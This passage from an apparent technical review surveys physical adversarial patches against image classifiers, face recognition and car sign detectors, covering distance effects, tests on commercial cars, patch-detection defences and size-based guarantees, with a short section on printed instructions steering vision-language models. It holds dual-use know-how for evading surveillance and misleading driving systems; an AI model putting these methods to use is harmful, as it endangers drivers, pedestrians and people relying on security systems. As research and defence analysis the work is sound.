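| 30 ft | 71% | 60% | 76% |
| 40 ft | 78% | 54% | 68% |

Steep angles probably explain some of the failures, but they cannot explain all of them, because the lettering also failed straight on at 5 feet. The rectangles' probability dropped from 64% straight on at 5 feet to between 37% and 53% at the steeper angles, but their margin was large enough that they still succeeded.

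Eykholt and colleagues suggest that "region mismatches" may have weakened the lettering, presumably meaning that the stickers were not exactly where the mask had put them. Eight letters have more edges to line up by hand than four rectangles do. But once the software has resized the crop, a misplaced sticker is off by the same share of the picture at 5 feet as at 40. Misplacement could have left the lettering with little margin for error, but it would not explain why the lettering failed only up close.

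The viewing angle and the amount of shrinking also differ at close range. A camera one foot above or below the centre of the sign views it at an angle of 11 degrees from 5 feet away but only 1.4 degrees from 40 feet. The software also has to shrink close photographs much more. With the example camera used earlier, a 30-inch sign spans about 830 pixels at 5 feet and 104 at 40 feet, so the software must shrink it about 26 times at 5 feet but only about 3 times at 40 feet to reach 32 pixels. Software that skips pixels instead of averaging them could badly distort thin letters at 5 feet. Nobody has tested either explanation on these signs.

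The same calculation shows why distance weakened the attacks so little. Even at 40 feet, the camera recorded about three times as many pixels across the sign as the classifier uses, and the cells of the poster's pattern were large enough to survive. The test therefore didn't reach the distances at which a camera would start to lose these patterns.

The 66.7% figure also depends on the choice of positions, since eight of the 15 photographs were taken from 5 or 10 feet. If each of the seven distances counted equally, the lettering would score about 84%. An attack failure that close would hardly help a driver anyway, because Evtimov and colleagues give the minimum stopping distance at 30 mph as about 45 feet.

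At steep angles, the rectangles came out too narrow after resizing, so the team manually made the physical stickers wider than the computed ones. A strip 50 mm wide covers only about two of the 32 pixels across the classifier's input, so losing half a pixel matters much more than it would for a poster.

A faint pattern in a small region worked less well at a distance in one test, but a repeat did not show the same decline. The team changed only the arrow on an 18-inch right-turn sign and raised λ to keep the change subtle. In the 2017 version, the classifier misclassified all 15 photographs, but only 10 as "stop", the intended label. Four of the other five were straight-on views from 20 feet or more. In the 2018 version's repeat, it classified 11 of 15 as "stop", and only one of the four misses was from beyond 10 feet.

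### Driving past the stickers

The 2017 version has no test from a moving car. For the 2018 version, Eykholt and colleagues tested the poster and the rectangles, but not the lettering, with a phone fixed to a car. They started filming about 250 feet (76 m) from the sign and drove towards it at up to 20 mph, then cropped every tenth frame to the sign. The classifier gave the attacker's label in all the frames of the poster and 84.8% of the frames of the rectangles.

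At a steady speed, only about a sixth of those frames would come from within 40 feet, so this test covers much longer distances than the stationary one. At 250 feet, the example camera would record the sign about 17 pixels wide, narrower than the classifier's 32. But the published rate combines all the frames, so it does not show at what distances the 15% of failures occurred.

Eykholt and colleagues made similar rectangles for a second classifier, trained on German signs but with American stop signs in place of the German ones. The attack succeeded in 12 of 15 stationary photographs and 87.5% of the drive-by frames. All three stationary photographs in which it failed were taken at an angle. Straight on at 40 feet, the classifier gave the wrong label with 99% confidence.

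In these tests the researchers cropped each picture by hand to match the clean pictures they had used to compute the pattern. When they cropped at random but kept most of the sign in view, the rectangles produced the attacker's label 70% of the time on the first classifier and 60% on the second. The rectangles still caused a wrong label of some kind 90% of the time on the first and 100% on the second. Exact framing matters mainly to an attacker who needs a particular wrong label.

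### Eyeglass frames

An attacker trying to fool face recognition can confine the changes to eyeglass frames, which attract little notice because many people wear glasses. In *Accessorize to a Crime*, Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2016) printed patterned frames on glossy photo paper for about $0.22 a pair and stuck them to real frames. The printed frames covered about 6.5% of a 224 × 224 pixel face image, or about 3,300 pixels.

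They had first tried changing the whole face in image files. This always worked, and the average change was only 1.7 levels per pixel. But when they printed and scanned a perturbation, the average error was 22.9 levels, more than 13 times the size of the change, so a pattern that faint would have disappeared in printing.

The search for the frames' pattern resembles RP2, which borrowed its printability score from this work. The search minimises the loss summed over 30 to 50 photographs of the wearer, plus penalties for rough patterns and unprintable colours. At each step the software shifts the frames by up to three pixels and rotates them by up to four degrees, because glasses slip. The attacker can try to make the network name a chosen person (impersonation) or any wrong person (dodging).

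Three of the researchers wore the frames in a room without outside windows. They stood at one fixed distance from the camera, kept a neutral expression and moved their heads slightly. One network knew ten people and the other 143. The last column counts a success only if the network's confidence also passed a threshold:

| Network | Wearer | Dodging | Person to impersonate | Impersonation | With threshold |
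|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 people | A | 100% | Milla Jovovich | 88% | 48% |
| 10 people | B | 97% | Wearer C | 88% | 75% |
| 10 people | C | 80% | Clive Owen | 16% | 0% |
| 143 people | A | 100% | John Malkovich | 100% | 100% |
| 143 people | B | 100% | Colin Powell | 16% | 0% |
| 143 people | C | 100% | Carson Daly | 100% | 100% |

Dodging was reliable, but impersonation depended heavily on the pair of faces. A system that rejects uncertain matches would have stopped two of the six impersonations and weakened two more.

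With frames of the normal size, Wearer C never dodged recognition by the smaller network. Sharif and colleagues suspect that the network had learned to associate glasses with him, because he was the only person who wore them in its training pictures. Larger frames, covering 10% of the picture, raised his success rate to 80% but were more conspicuous.

### Frames that resemble real designs

The 2016 frames had the shape of ordinary glasses but not the colouring. In *A General Framework for Adversarial Examples with Objectives*, Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2018) first tried to fix this with rules, such as starting from a solid colour or requiring a symmetrical pattern. These rules helped little, partly because real frames are not always symmetrical. So they trained a GAN on pictures of real frames, then trained its generator further to produce designs that also fooled the face recogniser.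 They kept this stage short because longer training made the frames conspicuous.

In a user study, participants could tell the older patterns from real eyeglass designs, and the new frames were less conspicuous. When the frames also had to fool an attack detector, they still worked but became easier for people to notice.

In the physical test, three wearers again stood at a fixed distance but turned their heads further. Impersonation succeeded about 70% of the time on average, compared with 31% for the older method. This gap is hard to interpret, partly because the researchers tried another randomly chosen target when an impersonation failed. These failures often happened because the colours were too extreme to print. The older method had also averaged 68% over the six impersonations of 2016, so its score depends heavily on the targets, the networks and the amount of head movement.

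The improvement was clearer for dodging. On a ten-person network, the researcher who had been wearer C dodged in none of the frames with the older method and in all of them with the new one. The team also trained versions for changing light, which dodged the same network in 93% to 100% of frames at brightness levels ranging from a dim corridor to a bright shop.

Both sets of frames came from attackers who knew the network. *FACESEC*, a later evaluation of five face-recognition systems, found that an attacker without full access gains much more from knowing the network's architecture than from knowing its training data.

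### Area, contrast and distance

In Goodfellow and colleagues' simple weighted classifier, changing fewer pixels requires a proportionally larger change to each, which allows a rough estimate of the contrast a small region needs. Frames that cover 6.5% of the picture would need changes about 15 times as large as a perturbation that covers all of it. Changes averaging 1.7 levels worked on whole faces, so the frames would need changes of about 26 levels.

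The real requirement was higher. Sharif and colleagues tested different limits on the change to each pixel inside the frames, using image files and four networks. They counted dodging as successful only if the correct person's probability fell below 1%, and impersonation only if the target's rose above 92%:

| Limit on the change to a pixel | Dodging | Impersonation |
|---|---|---|
| 31 levels | 37–85% | 3–13% |
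| 120 levels | 100% | 78–100% |
| None | 100% | 88–100% |

A limit of 31 levels is almost twice the largest limit that Kurakin and colleagues used on whole pictures. The strict scoring explains part of the difference from the estimate of 26. The position of the frames probably explains some of it too, since the attacker cannot move them to the pixels that matter most.

A sticker can use high contrast freely because it is supposed to be visible, and high contrast helps the pattern survive printing and haze. But the region still covers fewer pixels as distance increases. Suppose the face picture covers 200 mm. The example camera records it at about 220 pixels across from 1.5 m, close to the network's input size. From 10 m it records 33 pixels across, and only about 70 pixels in total fall on the frames, down from about 3,300. The 2016 and 2018 tests used a fixed distance in a room, so they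 do not show whether the frames would work from 10 m.

A sticker covers the same share of a sign at any distance, but as the sign gets farther away, a larger share of the sticker's pixels lie along its border, where they can easily mix the sticker's colour with the sign's. In the example camera's image, a sticker 100 mm by 200 mm covers about 17 by 33 pixels at 10 m, and fewer than a fifth of them lie along the border. At 40 m it covers about 4 by 8 pixels, and 20 of those 32 lie along the border.

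Eykholt and colleagues also put stickers on smaller objects, but these attacks weakened with distance. A sticker on a microwave oven made a classifier report a phone in nine of ten photographs, but the probability it gave to "phone" was 78% at 2 feet, 20% at 15 feet and 31% at 20 feet. A sticker on a coffee mug, meant to make the classifier report a cash machine, worked in the nine closest photographs but failed in four of the five farthest, taken from 24 to 32 inches (61 to 81 cm). At 32 inches the mug would still be about 230 pixels tall on the example camera, so loss of detail is unlikely to be the main reason for the failures. The change of scale may matter more.

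### Ordinary stickers in chosen places

An attacker can also leave the sticker's colours alone and choose only where to put it. Wei, Guo and Yu (2021), in *Adversarial Sticker*, took ordinary cartoon-like stickers and searched for the position and angle that would make a face recogniser fail. Colour errors in printing don't affect the sticker's placement.

The search needs no gradient, only the network's output probabilities. The software tries a sticker in 120 random positions, then spends up to 30 rounds replacing each position whenever it finds a better one. It avoids the eyes and mouth, both to look natural and to pass checks for a live person. When the researchers tried every position on 2,000 faces, the successful ones nearly always clustered together, so the search looks near positions that already work.

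In one digital test, dodging with the most effective sticker succeeded on 64% to 76% of the faces, depending on the network, after about 500 queries. Trying every position at 30 angles took about 12,000 queries and raised the rate by only 3 to 4 points, so the sticker failed on at least a fifth of the faces wherever it was placed. An attacker who controls only position and angle has far less freedom than one who can choose thousands of colours.

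Wei, Guo and Yu also report that eyeglass frames fooled the same networks only 10% to 21% of the time. That comparison favours the stickers, because the frames were computed on a different network while the sticker search could query the target directly. On a commercial face-recognition service, dodging with the stickers succeeded on 39% to 46% of the image files.

In the physical test, volunteers wore the stickers and turned their heads, and the networks misidentified them in 82% to 98% of frames. When the search did not account for how a sticker bends around a cheek, the rate dropped to between 33% and 60%. These rates come from a small group of wearers, so they are not directly comparable with the lower digital rates.

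Training a network on pictures with one sticker lowered that sticker's success rate by 16 to 19 points, but lowered a different sticker's by only 2 to 3. This limits the defense, because a defender cannot collect every sticker in advance.

The same method made a YOLO detector fail on 83.5% of traffic signs in image files. The physical evidence is limited to examples with two real signs, photographed from about 1 m and 3 m, including a 100 km/h limit sign that the detector classified as 40 or 30. There is no success rate for these physical tests, and 3 m is too close to show whether a small sticker would fool a detector in an approaching car.

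### One sticker for many signs

Each of these stickers suits one object. Etim and Szefer (2025), in *Adversarial Universal Stickers*, looked for a plain black or white rectangle that would work in the same place on any sign. They overlaid the outlines of several signs to find the area they shared, then tried rectangles at every position in it, with widths and heights from 5% to 50% of the sign's.

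The best single black sticker measured 40% by 50% of the sign. The classifier most often mistook the sign for a pedestrian crossing, and its average confidence in its wrong answers was over 80%. With the best white sticker, which measured 25% by 35%, that average was only about 42%.

On a 30-inch sign, the black sticker would be about 305 mm by 381 mm. The example camera would record it as roughly 13 by 16 pixels at 40 m, so distance would hardly affect it. But a black rectangle that large hides much of the sign's printing and a person would notice it at once, so it covers up the sign more than it disguises a pattern.

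"Universal" is also a strong word for such limited evidence. Etim and Szefer tested one Street View photograph of each of three signs on one classifier, and added the stickers digitally. They chose the best sticker positions using the same three photographs on which they reported results. A test on other signs, or on other photographs of the same signs, would show whether the positions generalise.

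### Logos and lettering on blank signs

Sitawarin and colleagues' altered logos, described earlier, also rely on a mask. In the short version of that work, Sitawarin, Bhagoji and colleagues (2018), in *Rogue Signs*, minimise:

c × (average attack loss over simulated views) + max(‖δ‖, L)

The second term penalises larger perturbations more heavily, but the penalty is the same for all sizes up to L. If L is 10, perturbations of size 6 and size 10 receive the same penalty, so making the change fainter than 10 doesn't improve the score. The researchers added this floor because very small perturbations can disappear in printing and filming. A norm bound, by contrast, only limits how large a perturbation can be.

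For a logo, the penalty keeps the design recognisable. For a custom sign, the attacker starts with a blank coloured disc, draws a mask in the shape of words or a picture, and runs a search to fill it with any colours that help fool the classifier. One such sign read "Hello, World", and the classifier labelled it a stop sign with complete confidence.

The drive-by tests used prints 30 inches wide and began only 80 feet (24 m) away, at about 10 mph. The short version reports success rates of 56.6% for the logo and 95.2% for the custom sign, which differ slightly from those in the fuller version. Having to preserve a familiar logo seems to make the attack much less successful, while an unfamiliar sign can use whatever colours work. The rates leave out frames in which the system detected no sign, so they don't show how often the attack would succeed over the whole approach.

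### Words that a model can read

The words "Hello, World" and "LOVE HATE" only give the mask a shape that people will accept. Their meaning was irrelevant to the RP2 classifier, which sorted images into 17 types of road sign. Other words with strokes in similar places could have worked as well.

A vision-language model can often read the text in a picture, so written words can also affect it through their meaning. A sheet of paper with the wrong name for an object, or with an instruction such as "turn left", might change the model's answer. The attacker would need no gradient, special colours or mask. A simple way to distinguish this attack from one that depends on coloured shapes would be to rearrange the letters. That should ruin an attack that depends on reading, but the other kind should still work if the shapes and colours stay in place.

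Distance should also affect them differently. Black letters on white paper have far more contrast than faint noise, but the model must be able to read them. A capital E has three bars and two gaps, so a camera needs at least five pixels of height to record it. For letters 100 mm tall, the example camera reaches that minimum at about 33 m. If software then shrinks the frame to a third of its width, the limit drops to 11 m, and blur or misalignment with the pixels would reduce it further. The drive-by results for the custom sign don't test this limit, because its coloured letters could still fool the classifier when they were too small to read.

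Readable words are also harder to disguise from people. A passer-by may ignore "LOVE HATE" as graffiti, but can read an instruction addressed to a car as easily as the model can. The attacker has to choose words that seem to belong where they are, such as those of an advertisement or a notice.

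## Results on moving vehicles, commercial systems and patch detectors

Most success rates for physical patterns count single frames, but a car's software combines detections over time before it acts. Detecting a sign also hardly matters once the car is too close to stop for it. Surveillance systems combine frames too, and a defender can add a program that removes suspicious patches before the image reaches the detector.

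### From missed frames to a missed stop

A driving system passes its detections to a tracker, which links detections of the same object across frames into a track. To ignore brief errors, the tracker starts a track only after several detections in a row and deletes it only after several misses in a row. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023) takes the thresholds in Apollo, Baidu's driving software, to be four detections and six misses.

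Suppose a car approaches a stop sign at 35 mph (15.65 m/s) with a camera that takes 20 frames per second, so it moves 0.78 m between frames. If it can brake at 6 m/s², it needs this distance to stop:

v² / 2a = 15.65² / 12 ≈ 20.4 m

The detector would find a clean sign from 50 m. A pattern hides the sign in every frame until the car is 24 m away, and in none after that. The fourth detection comes at 24 − 3 × 0.78 ≈ 21.7 m, just early enough for the car to stop. If the pattern works until 22 m instead, the pattern's success rate over the whole 50 m rises only from 52% to 56%, but the fourth detection comes at 19.7 m and the car overruns the line.

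The outcome depends as much on the car's braking as on the pattern. If the car brakes more gently, at 3.4 m/s², it needs 36 m to stop, so a pattern that stopped working at 38 m would already have achieved its purpose, despite a success rate of only 24%. The example ignores processing delays and assumes that the car keeps braking once it has started.

The camera records the least detail on the part of the approach that determines how the car responds. Between 50 m and 20 m from the sign, one pixel of the example camera covers 30 to 12 mm of the sign. A pattern that works only at close range could therefore succeed in many of the counted frames and still have no effect on the car.

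### Stop signs in a driving simulator

Wang and colleagues tested this with full-size prints of stop-sign patterns from Eykholt and colleagues, Zhao and colleagues, and Jia and colleagues. They put each sign at the roadside and filmed it from 45 m to 4 m away, along the path a car would take. They measured how often a detector missed the sign in each of nine distance ranges, then made a driving simulator drop detections at the same rates. The simulated car had a tracker, Apollo's route planner and ordinary speed and steering controls. It made ten runs at each of 25, 30 and 35 mph.

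The car stopped for all the patterned signs at every speed where it reliably stopped for a clean one. Yet the highest frame-by-frame attack success rate had been 71.2%, for Eykholt and colleagues' pattern against YOLOv2.

Much of that 71.2% was not caused by the pattern, because YOLOv2 also missed the clean sign. It never detected a clean sign beyond 20 m, and its average miss rate for a clean sign over the same nine ranges was 66.4%. Between 10 and 15 m, it detected the patterned sign slightly more often than the clean one.

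The researchers blame two choices in how attackers had simulated distance. First, the attackers sampled all apparent sizes equally often. But a sign's width in pixels, n = W f / d, changes slowly while the car is far away. At constant speed v, with η frames per second, the camera records this many frames for each pixel of growth:

frames per pixel = η W f / (v n²)

In the example camera's image, a 0.75 m sign grows from 31 to 62 pixels between 40 m and 20 m, and from 62 to 125 pixels between 20 m and 10 m. The first stretch takes twice as many frames as the second, but sampling pixel sizes equally gives it half as many samples. Attackers also spent effort on distances where the car could no longer stop. Wang and colleagues corrected the sampling and limited it to the range between the braking distance and the farthest point at which the detector finds a clean sign.

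For Jia and colleagues' attack on YOLOv5, the change shows where the effort went. These are the shares of frames in which the detector missed the sign:

| Distance | Clean sign | Original pattern | Redesigned pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–10 m | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 10–15 m | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| 15–20 m | 0% | 0.3% | 47% |
| 20–25 m | 1% | 12% | 93% |
| 25–30 m | 11% | 52% | 99.7% |
| 30–35 m | 48% | 96% | 100% |

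At 35 mph, the redesigned pattern made the car drive through the stop sign in all ten trials, although the detector found the sign in every frame between 5 and 10 m. At 30 mph, it worked in eight trials. At 25 mph, where the car needs only about 10 m to stop, the pattern failed until the team added a total variation penalty, and then it worked in one trial out of ten. Across all the patterns and speeds, the violation rate rose from zero to about 70%. Correcting only the sampling raised it to about 20%, and limiting only the range raised it to about 28%.

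The original result of zero also depends on the brakes and the tracker. When the team tried other settings with Jia and colleagues' unmodified pattern at 35 mph, the car ran the sign in 18% of runs on average. With gentle braking, the rate was 20% under Apollo's tracker settings and 50% under those of Autoware.AI, another driving system, while with hard braking it was zero under both. Some of the violations might have happened without the pattern, since a gently braking car needs 36 m to stop and YOLOv5 detected a clean sign in only a quarter of frames between 35 and 40 m.

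The simulator may also understate the attacks because it drops each detection independently. If a detector misses 60% of frames at random, it misses any given six frames in a row only about 5% of the time. A real pattern tends to succeed and fail in stretches, so the same 60% miss rate can produce gaps long enough to delete a track.

The results for pedestrians were much less reassuring than those for signs. A published adversarial T-shirt, added digitally to real video, led to collisions in 47% of simulated runs, and a redesigned version led to collisions in 82%. The published comparison covers only these two shirts, so part of the 47% may come from detectors that find pedestrians late whatever they wear.

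### Production cars that remember signs

The same laboratory then tested commercial cars. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, borrowed or rented four models from 2023 and 2024, all from brands among the 15 best-selling in the US. They reproduced three hiding attacks, again those of Eykholt, Zhao and Jia and their colleagues. Because the cars' own software is secret, they computed the attack patterns against YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN instead. One car recognises only stop signs, two only speed limits and one both. With two versions of each attack, this made 30 combinations of car, sign type and attack.

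The researchers drove towards each sign three times on the roof of a car park, at 5 mph from about 50 m. An attack counted as a success if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it. All four cars displayed the clean signs every time. Only two of the 30 combinations (6.7%) fooled a car. The original papers had reported an average success rate of 51.6% against detectors the attacker had not studied.

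Both successful attacks used stop signs against the car that recognises both kinds of sign, and both worked in all three runs. One was Eykholt and colleagues' attack, computed against Faster R-CNN, and the other was Zhao and colleagues', computed against YOLOv5. So a pattern made without access to a commercial system can reliably fool it, but an attacker has little way of knowing which pattern will fool which car.

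The slow approach helped the cars detect the sign. A car covers 50 m in about 22 seconds at 5 mph and about three seconds at 35 mph, so each car had roughly seven times as many frames to work with. The test also checked only the display, not whether a car would have braked.

Wang and colleagues suspected that the cars store detected signs in memory. They displayed a sign in front of a parked car for one or three seconds, hid it, waited up to a minute and drove the car past the spot. Three of the four cars still reacted as though the sign were there. Ordinary object tracking would have dropped the sign within about three seconds.

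Memory makes hiding attacks harder, because a single moment of recognition can undo everything the pattern achieved before and after it. It makes appearing attacks easier for the same reason. Suppose the approach contains m periods, each just long enough for the car to memorise a sign, and the attack succeeds in each period with probability x:

P(hiding succeeds) = xᵐ

P(appearing succeeds) = 1 − (1 − x)ᵐ

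With x = 0.5 and m = 5, hiding a sign succeeds 3% of the time and making one appear succeeds 97% of the time. If a car travelling at speed v can see a sign from distance d and needs time t to memorise it, then m = d / (vt).

When this model is applied to frame-by-frame measurements of the printed signs, the success rate of Eykholt and colleagues' hiding attack falls from 57% to 7%, Jia and colleagues' from 48% to 5%, and Zhao and colleagues' from 87% to 45%. These figures assume that the attacker knows the detector. Zhao and colleagues' nested poster raised an appearing attack's frame-by-frame success rate by 22 percentage points, but it looks less worthwhile once the model accounts for memory, because the simpler design already succeeds 98% of the time.

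These percentages depend on generous assumptions about the cars. The team averaged over values of t from 0.05 to 1 second, although the tests show only that one second is enough. At 0.05 seconds, one correct frame would defeat a hiding attack. Multiplying the probabilities also assumes that success in one period is independent of success in the next.

Memory also does not fully explain the failures on the roof. The one car that showed no long memory resisted every attack in all 18 runs, while the only car that any attack fooled had a memory of at least a minute. Differences between the cars' secret networks and the two detectors used to design the attacks probably explain much of the failure.

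### False signs on commercial systems

If the memory model is right, an attacker does better to make a car detect a fake sign than to hide a real one. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) used a diffusion model to make pictures that look like logos and graffiti but that cars detect as traffic signs. They report a 97% success rate on commercial systems from two leading car brands, with two types of sign in different positions. In simulation, the pictures always caused an unnecessary emergency stop.

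The picture must be detected as a stop sign without looking like one to people. An earlier diffusion method failed to do this, and 68% of participants took its pictures for real traffic signs. Ma and colleagues added terms that suppress telltale features such as the word "STOP". The picture can go on a billboard or T-shirt instead of a sign, so inspecting the signs wouldn't reveal it.

Attacks that change one sign into another fall between hiding and appearing attacks. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reports that altered speed-limit signs consistently fooled a commercial system in real driving, and describes this as the first such demonstration. On a car that stores the signs it detects, the pattern would have to work in the last few metres if a later reading replaces an earlier one. Otherwise it would have to work at the far end of the detector's range, where it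 is hardest to control what the camera records.

### Work of 2026 on vehicles and surveillance cameras

*Beyond Crash* (2026) avoids the problem of changing distance by putting the pattern on another vehicle. The attacker's car drives in front of the victim and shows a patch that steers it towards a destination the attacker has chosen. Software estimates the victim's position, then adjusts the position of the attacker's car and changes the patch, so no single pattern has to work throughout an approach. The attack diverted the simulated victim on 34 of 39 routes, and the team also tried it on a small model car. It is far more elaborate than a sticker, and a vehicle that displays changing patterns is conspicuous.

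Another 2026 paper, *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms*, cites the simulator result on stop signs as a reason to test attacks on hardware that steers and brakes. It also notes that patches on the road surface have caused lane-keeping systems to leave their lane faster than a driver could react. The memory that protects a car from a hidden stop sign doesn't protect it from these attacks, because the car has to detect its lane continuously.

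Surveillance cameras usually watch a person for longer than a car's camera watches a sign. In the best result for Hu and colleagues' T-shirt, the detector still found the wearer in 24% of frames. If those detections were independent, the chance of escaping detection in ten frames would be 0.76¹⁰, or about 6%. The real chance of escaping is higher, because the detections are not independent and most systems need more than one to raise an alarm, but it is still much lower than the 76% chance for a single frame. Yan and colleagues had volunteers wear printed patches during normal activities in front of a camera, and report high success rates against detectors. A tracker that kept following the person through frames with missed detections would be a harder test.

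Dela Cruz and colleagues argue in their review that tracking also gives attackers new targets. Software that follows several people must decide which detection in each new frame belongs to which person. A pattern that makes it swap two identities could do more harm than one that briefly hides somebody, even though the detector never misses anyone. They also suggest treating disagreement between an ordinary and a thermal camera as a warning sign.

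### Filters that look for fine detail

Blurring and JPEG compression undo faint noise by removing fine detail, but a patch has strong contrast and large shapes that survive both. Defences against patches therefore try to find the patch and then smooth it or paint over it.

Local gradient smoothing detects areas where neighbouring pixels differ sharply, so it can miss coarser patterns. Of the two 16-pixel patterns in the discussion of total variation, the fine checkerboard A scored 18.7 and the coarser B, which survives distance better, scored 7.4. A threshold of 10 would catch A and miss B. An attacker who smooths a pattern so that it survives distance also removes much of the sharp variation that this filter detects.

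Jedi, another defence, looks for high entropy, a measure of how varied the pixel values are. In a simple version, if a share p of the pixels in a window has each value, then:

entropy = −Σ p log₂ p

A plain window scores 0. A and B both score 1 bit, because each is half black and half white. Rearranging the pixels into larger blocks helps the attacker only if the window is smaller than the blocks. A 2 × 2 pixel window inside one of B's blocks, for example, contains a single colour and scores 0.

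Ordinary scenes also contain fine detail. *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026) mentions adversarial patches made to look like QR codes, which people expect to look like random black and white squares. A filter sensitive enough to remove these patches would also damage real QR codes, and probably printed text and foliage.

Learned defences search for patches much as a detector searches for people. NAPGuard, for instance, is a network trained to draw boxes round patches, including natural-looking ones. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* compared nine defences, including both filters and learned defences, on pictures of people wearing patches, using 11 detectors. Average precision was 31% without a defence, 59% with Jedi, 72% with local gradient smoothing, and 76% to 77% with the three best defences, NAPGuard, PAD and NutNet. PAD took about 30 seconds per picture, during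 which a car at 35 mph would travel 470 m.

The benchmark also tested printed patches 3 to 9 m from a phone camera. Local gradient smoothing and NAPGuard could both remove a printed patch, but PAD often mistook people for patches and erased them, which achieves what the attacker wanted. All the defences did worst when the camera faced the patch nearly straight on.

### Whether natural-looking patches escape

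If a defence looks for strange, noisy areas, a patch that resembles a dog ought to get past it. The benchmark's results partly support this. The first three patches below are undisguised, and the last two came from the image generators of Hu and colleagues and Lin and colleagues. The figures are the detectors' average precision for people, so a lower figure means a stronger attack:

| Patch | No defence | SAC | NAPGuard | NutNet |
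|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thys and colleagues' patch | 34% | 52% | 74% | 72% |
| T-SEA, made to fool several detectors | 37% | 49% | 79% | 68% |
| TC-EGA, a clothing texture | 44% | 59% | 68% | 80% |
| Hu and colleagues' natural patch | 73% | 73% | 81% | 81% |
| Lin and colleagues' natural patch | 71% | 71% | 74% | 81% |

SAC, which is designed to outline the patch and black it out, made no difference to the natural-looking patches. NAPGuard improved the results by 24 to 43 points for undisguised patches but only 3 to 8 for natural-looking ones. It was also worse at locating the natural-looking patches, as the overlap between the area it marked and the true patch was 77% for T-SEA but 11% for Hu and colleagues' patch.

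But the natural patches had much less effect even without a defence, which left less damage for one to repair. With SAC, the undisguised patches were still far stronger attacks than the natural ones, and with NAPGuard, the strongest attack in the table was the undisguised clothing texture. Looking natural helped a patch escape notice by the software but didn't make it the best choice for an attacker. Hu and colleagues' tests had found their patches much stronger than this, leaving detectors with average precision of 9% to 43%, so the comparison might differ for patches tuned as carefully as theirs.

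*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* proposes that natural-looking patches escape defences because the defences were trained on too few of them. The usual explanation is that these patches contain less fine detail, but the paper measured the frequencies in five kinds of patch and found little difference at high frequencies between natural-looking and undisguised ones. After retraining on a larger collection of patches, NAPGuard raised average precision on Lin and colleagues' patch from 71% to 86%.

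The frequency measurements are good evidence against the simple version of the usual explanation. The retraining results are weaker evidence for the new explanation, because more examples would probably help a learned defence whatever had caused it to fail. Retraining also helped against two kinds of patch outside the collection, but unevenly. On one, a retrained defence called Adyolo improved only from 18% to 22%.

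Distance is a problem for these defences too. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025) tested NAPGuard on five collections of photographs. It found patches with an average precision of 99% on the collection it had been trained on, and between 43% and 58% on the other four, which contain higher-resolution photographs. It often drew its boxes too small or missed the patch, and the paper concludes that it performs poorly on small objects. The defence can therefore have trouble finding a patch at the long distances where the detector is easiest to fool.

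### Attackers who know the defence

An attacker who knows which filter a system uses can include it in the design. If D is the defence, s the detector's score and t a simulated view, the problem changes from minimising E[s(t(p))] to:

minimise E[s(D(t(p)))]

The search then favours patches that the filter does not alter. In the benchmark, attackers got past local gradient smoothing by making patches smoother, and they also bypassed SAC easily. *AdROD* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports similar weaknesses. Smooth textures passed through gradient filtering, and realistic patches with irregular shapes defeated SAC, which is designed for square ones.

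Jedi detects high entropy, and a defence called Zmask detects unusually strong activity inside the network. In the benchmark, suppressing either one also weakened the patch. This is better protection than PAD's, which held up well because its large, complex model made useful gradients hard to obtain, since a more patient attacker could search without gradients.

Wu and colleagues keep changing the detector instead. For each frame, a second network turns random numbers into small changes to the detector's weights, producing a new set of detectors. Each detector also receives a differently altered picture. The attacker may know everything except the random numbers. The system learns only from clean pictures, so it doesn't depend on having seen a particular style of patch. An attacker can still average over many random detectors, as EOT averages over views, but a pattern that fools most of them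 is harder to find.

Running ten detectors instead of one cut the processing rate from 66.9 to 5.4 frames per second on a computer suited to a car. At 35 mph, the car moves 2.9 m between frames at the slower rate, so it would travel 8.7 m while a tracker collected four detections in a row, compared with 0.7 m with one detector. A faster version runs one detector and uses the others only when a tracked object suddenly disappears. In simulation, this was fast enough to stop a car at a patched stop sign. It seems to depend on the single detector finding the sign at least briefly, since an object that was never tracked can't trigger the other detectors.

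### Guarantees that depend on size

Other defences assume that a patch covers at most a certain area and, rather than trying to recognise it, prove that no patch of that size can change the result, whatever it looks like. *PatchGuard* (2020) does this for classifiers by using small receptive fields and masking. A receptive field is the part of the picture that can influence one of the network's internal readings. In most networks it covers much of the picture, so a small patch can affect nearly every reading.

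Consider a simplified version in which each reading votes for a label. The picture is 224 pixels wide, each reading covers 17 × 17 pixels, and the readings are 8 pixels apart, which gives 26 × 26 = 676 votes. A square patch 32 pixels wide can touch at most this many readings in each direction:

(32 + 17 − 1) / 8 = 6

The patch can therefore change at most 36 votes. If every one of them switches from the correct label to the attacker's, the lead shrinks by 72, so any lead above 72 is safe. This limit doesn't depend on the patch's colour, texture or frequency, so it is the same for a picture of a dog, a rust stain or a block of noise.

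The guarantee weakens quickly as the patch grows. A patch 112 pixels wide, covering a quarter of the picture, can change 256 votes, so the guarantee holds only if the correct label leads by more than 512 out of 676. Zhao and colleagues' stickers covered a fifth to a quarter of a stop sign, and the camouflage clothing described earlier covers most of a person. A defense that assumes a limit on patch size offers little or no protection against attacks this large.

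Extending the method to detectors is harder, because objects can be anywhere and of any size. The benchmark tested two detector defences with guarantees against a single T-SEA patch on YOLOv3. Average precision rose from 32% to about 69% with either defence, compared with 78% for local gradient smoothing and 87% for NutNet. One of the two, ObjectSeeker, searches through possible patch locations, and the computation it needs grows steeply with the number of patches. The attack ignored the defences, so these figures show how much precision is lost in exchange for a guarantee. An attacker who optimises against NutNet can reduce its lead, but no attacker can get past a valid proof without breaking its assumption about patch size.

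### Use outside research

Researchers carried out all the successful attacks described here as demonstrations. The attacks on commercial cars took place under controlled conditions, and Wang and colleagues reported their findings to the manufacturers. None of these studies presents a confirmed case of someone using an optimised pattern against a deployed camera or vehicle for gain, mischief or protest.

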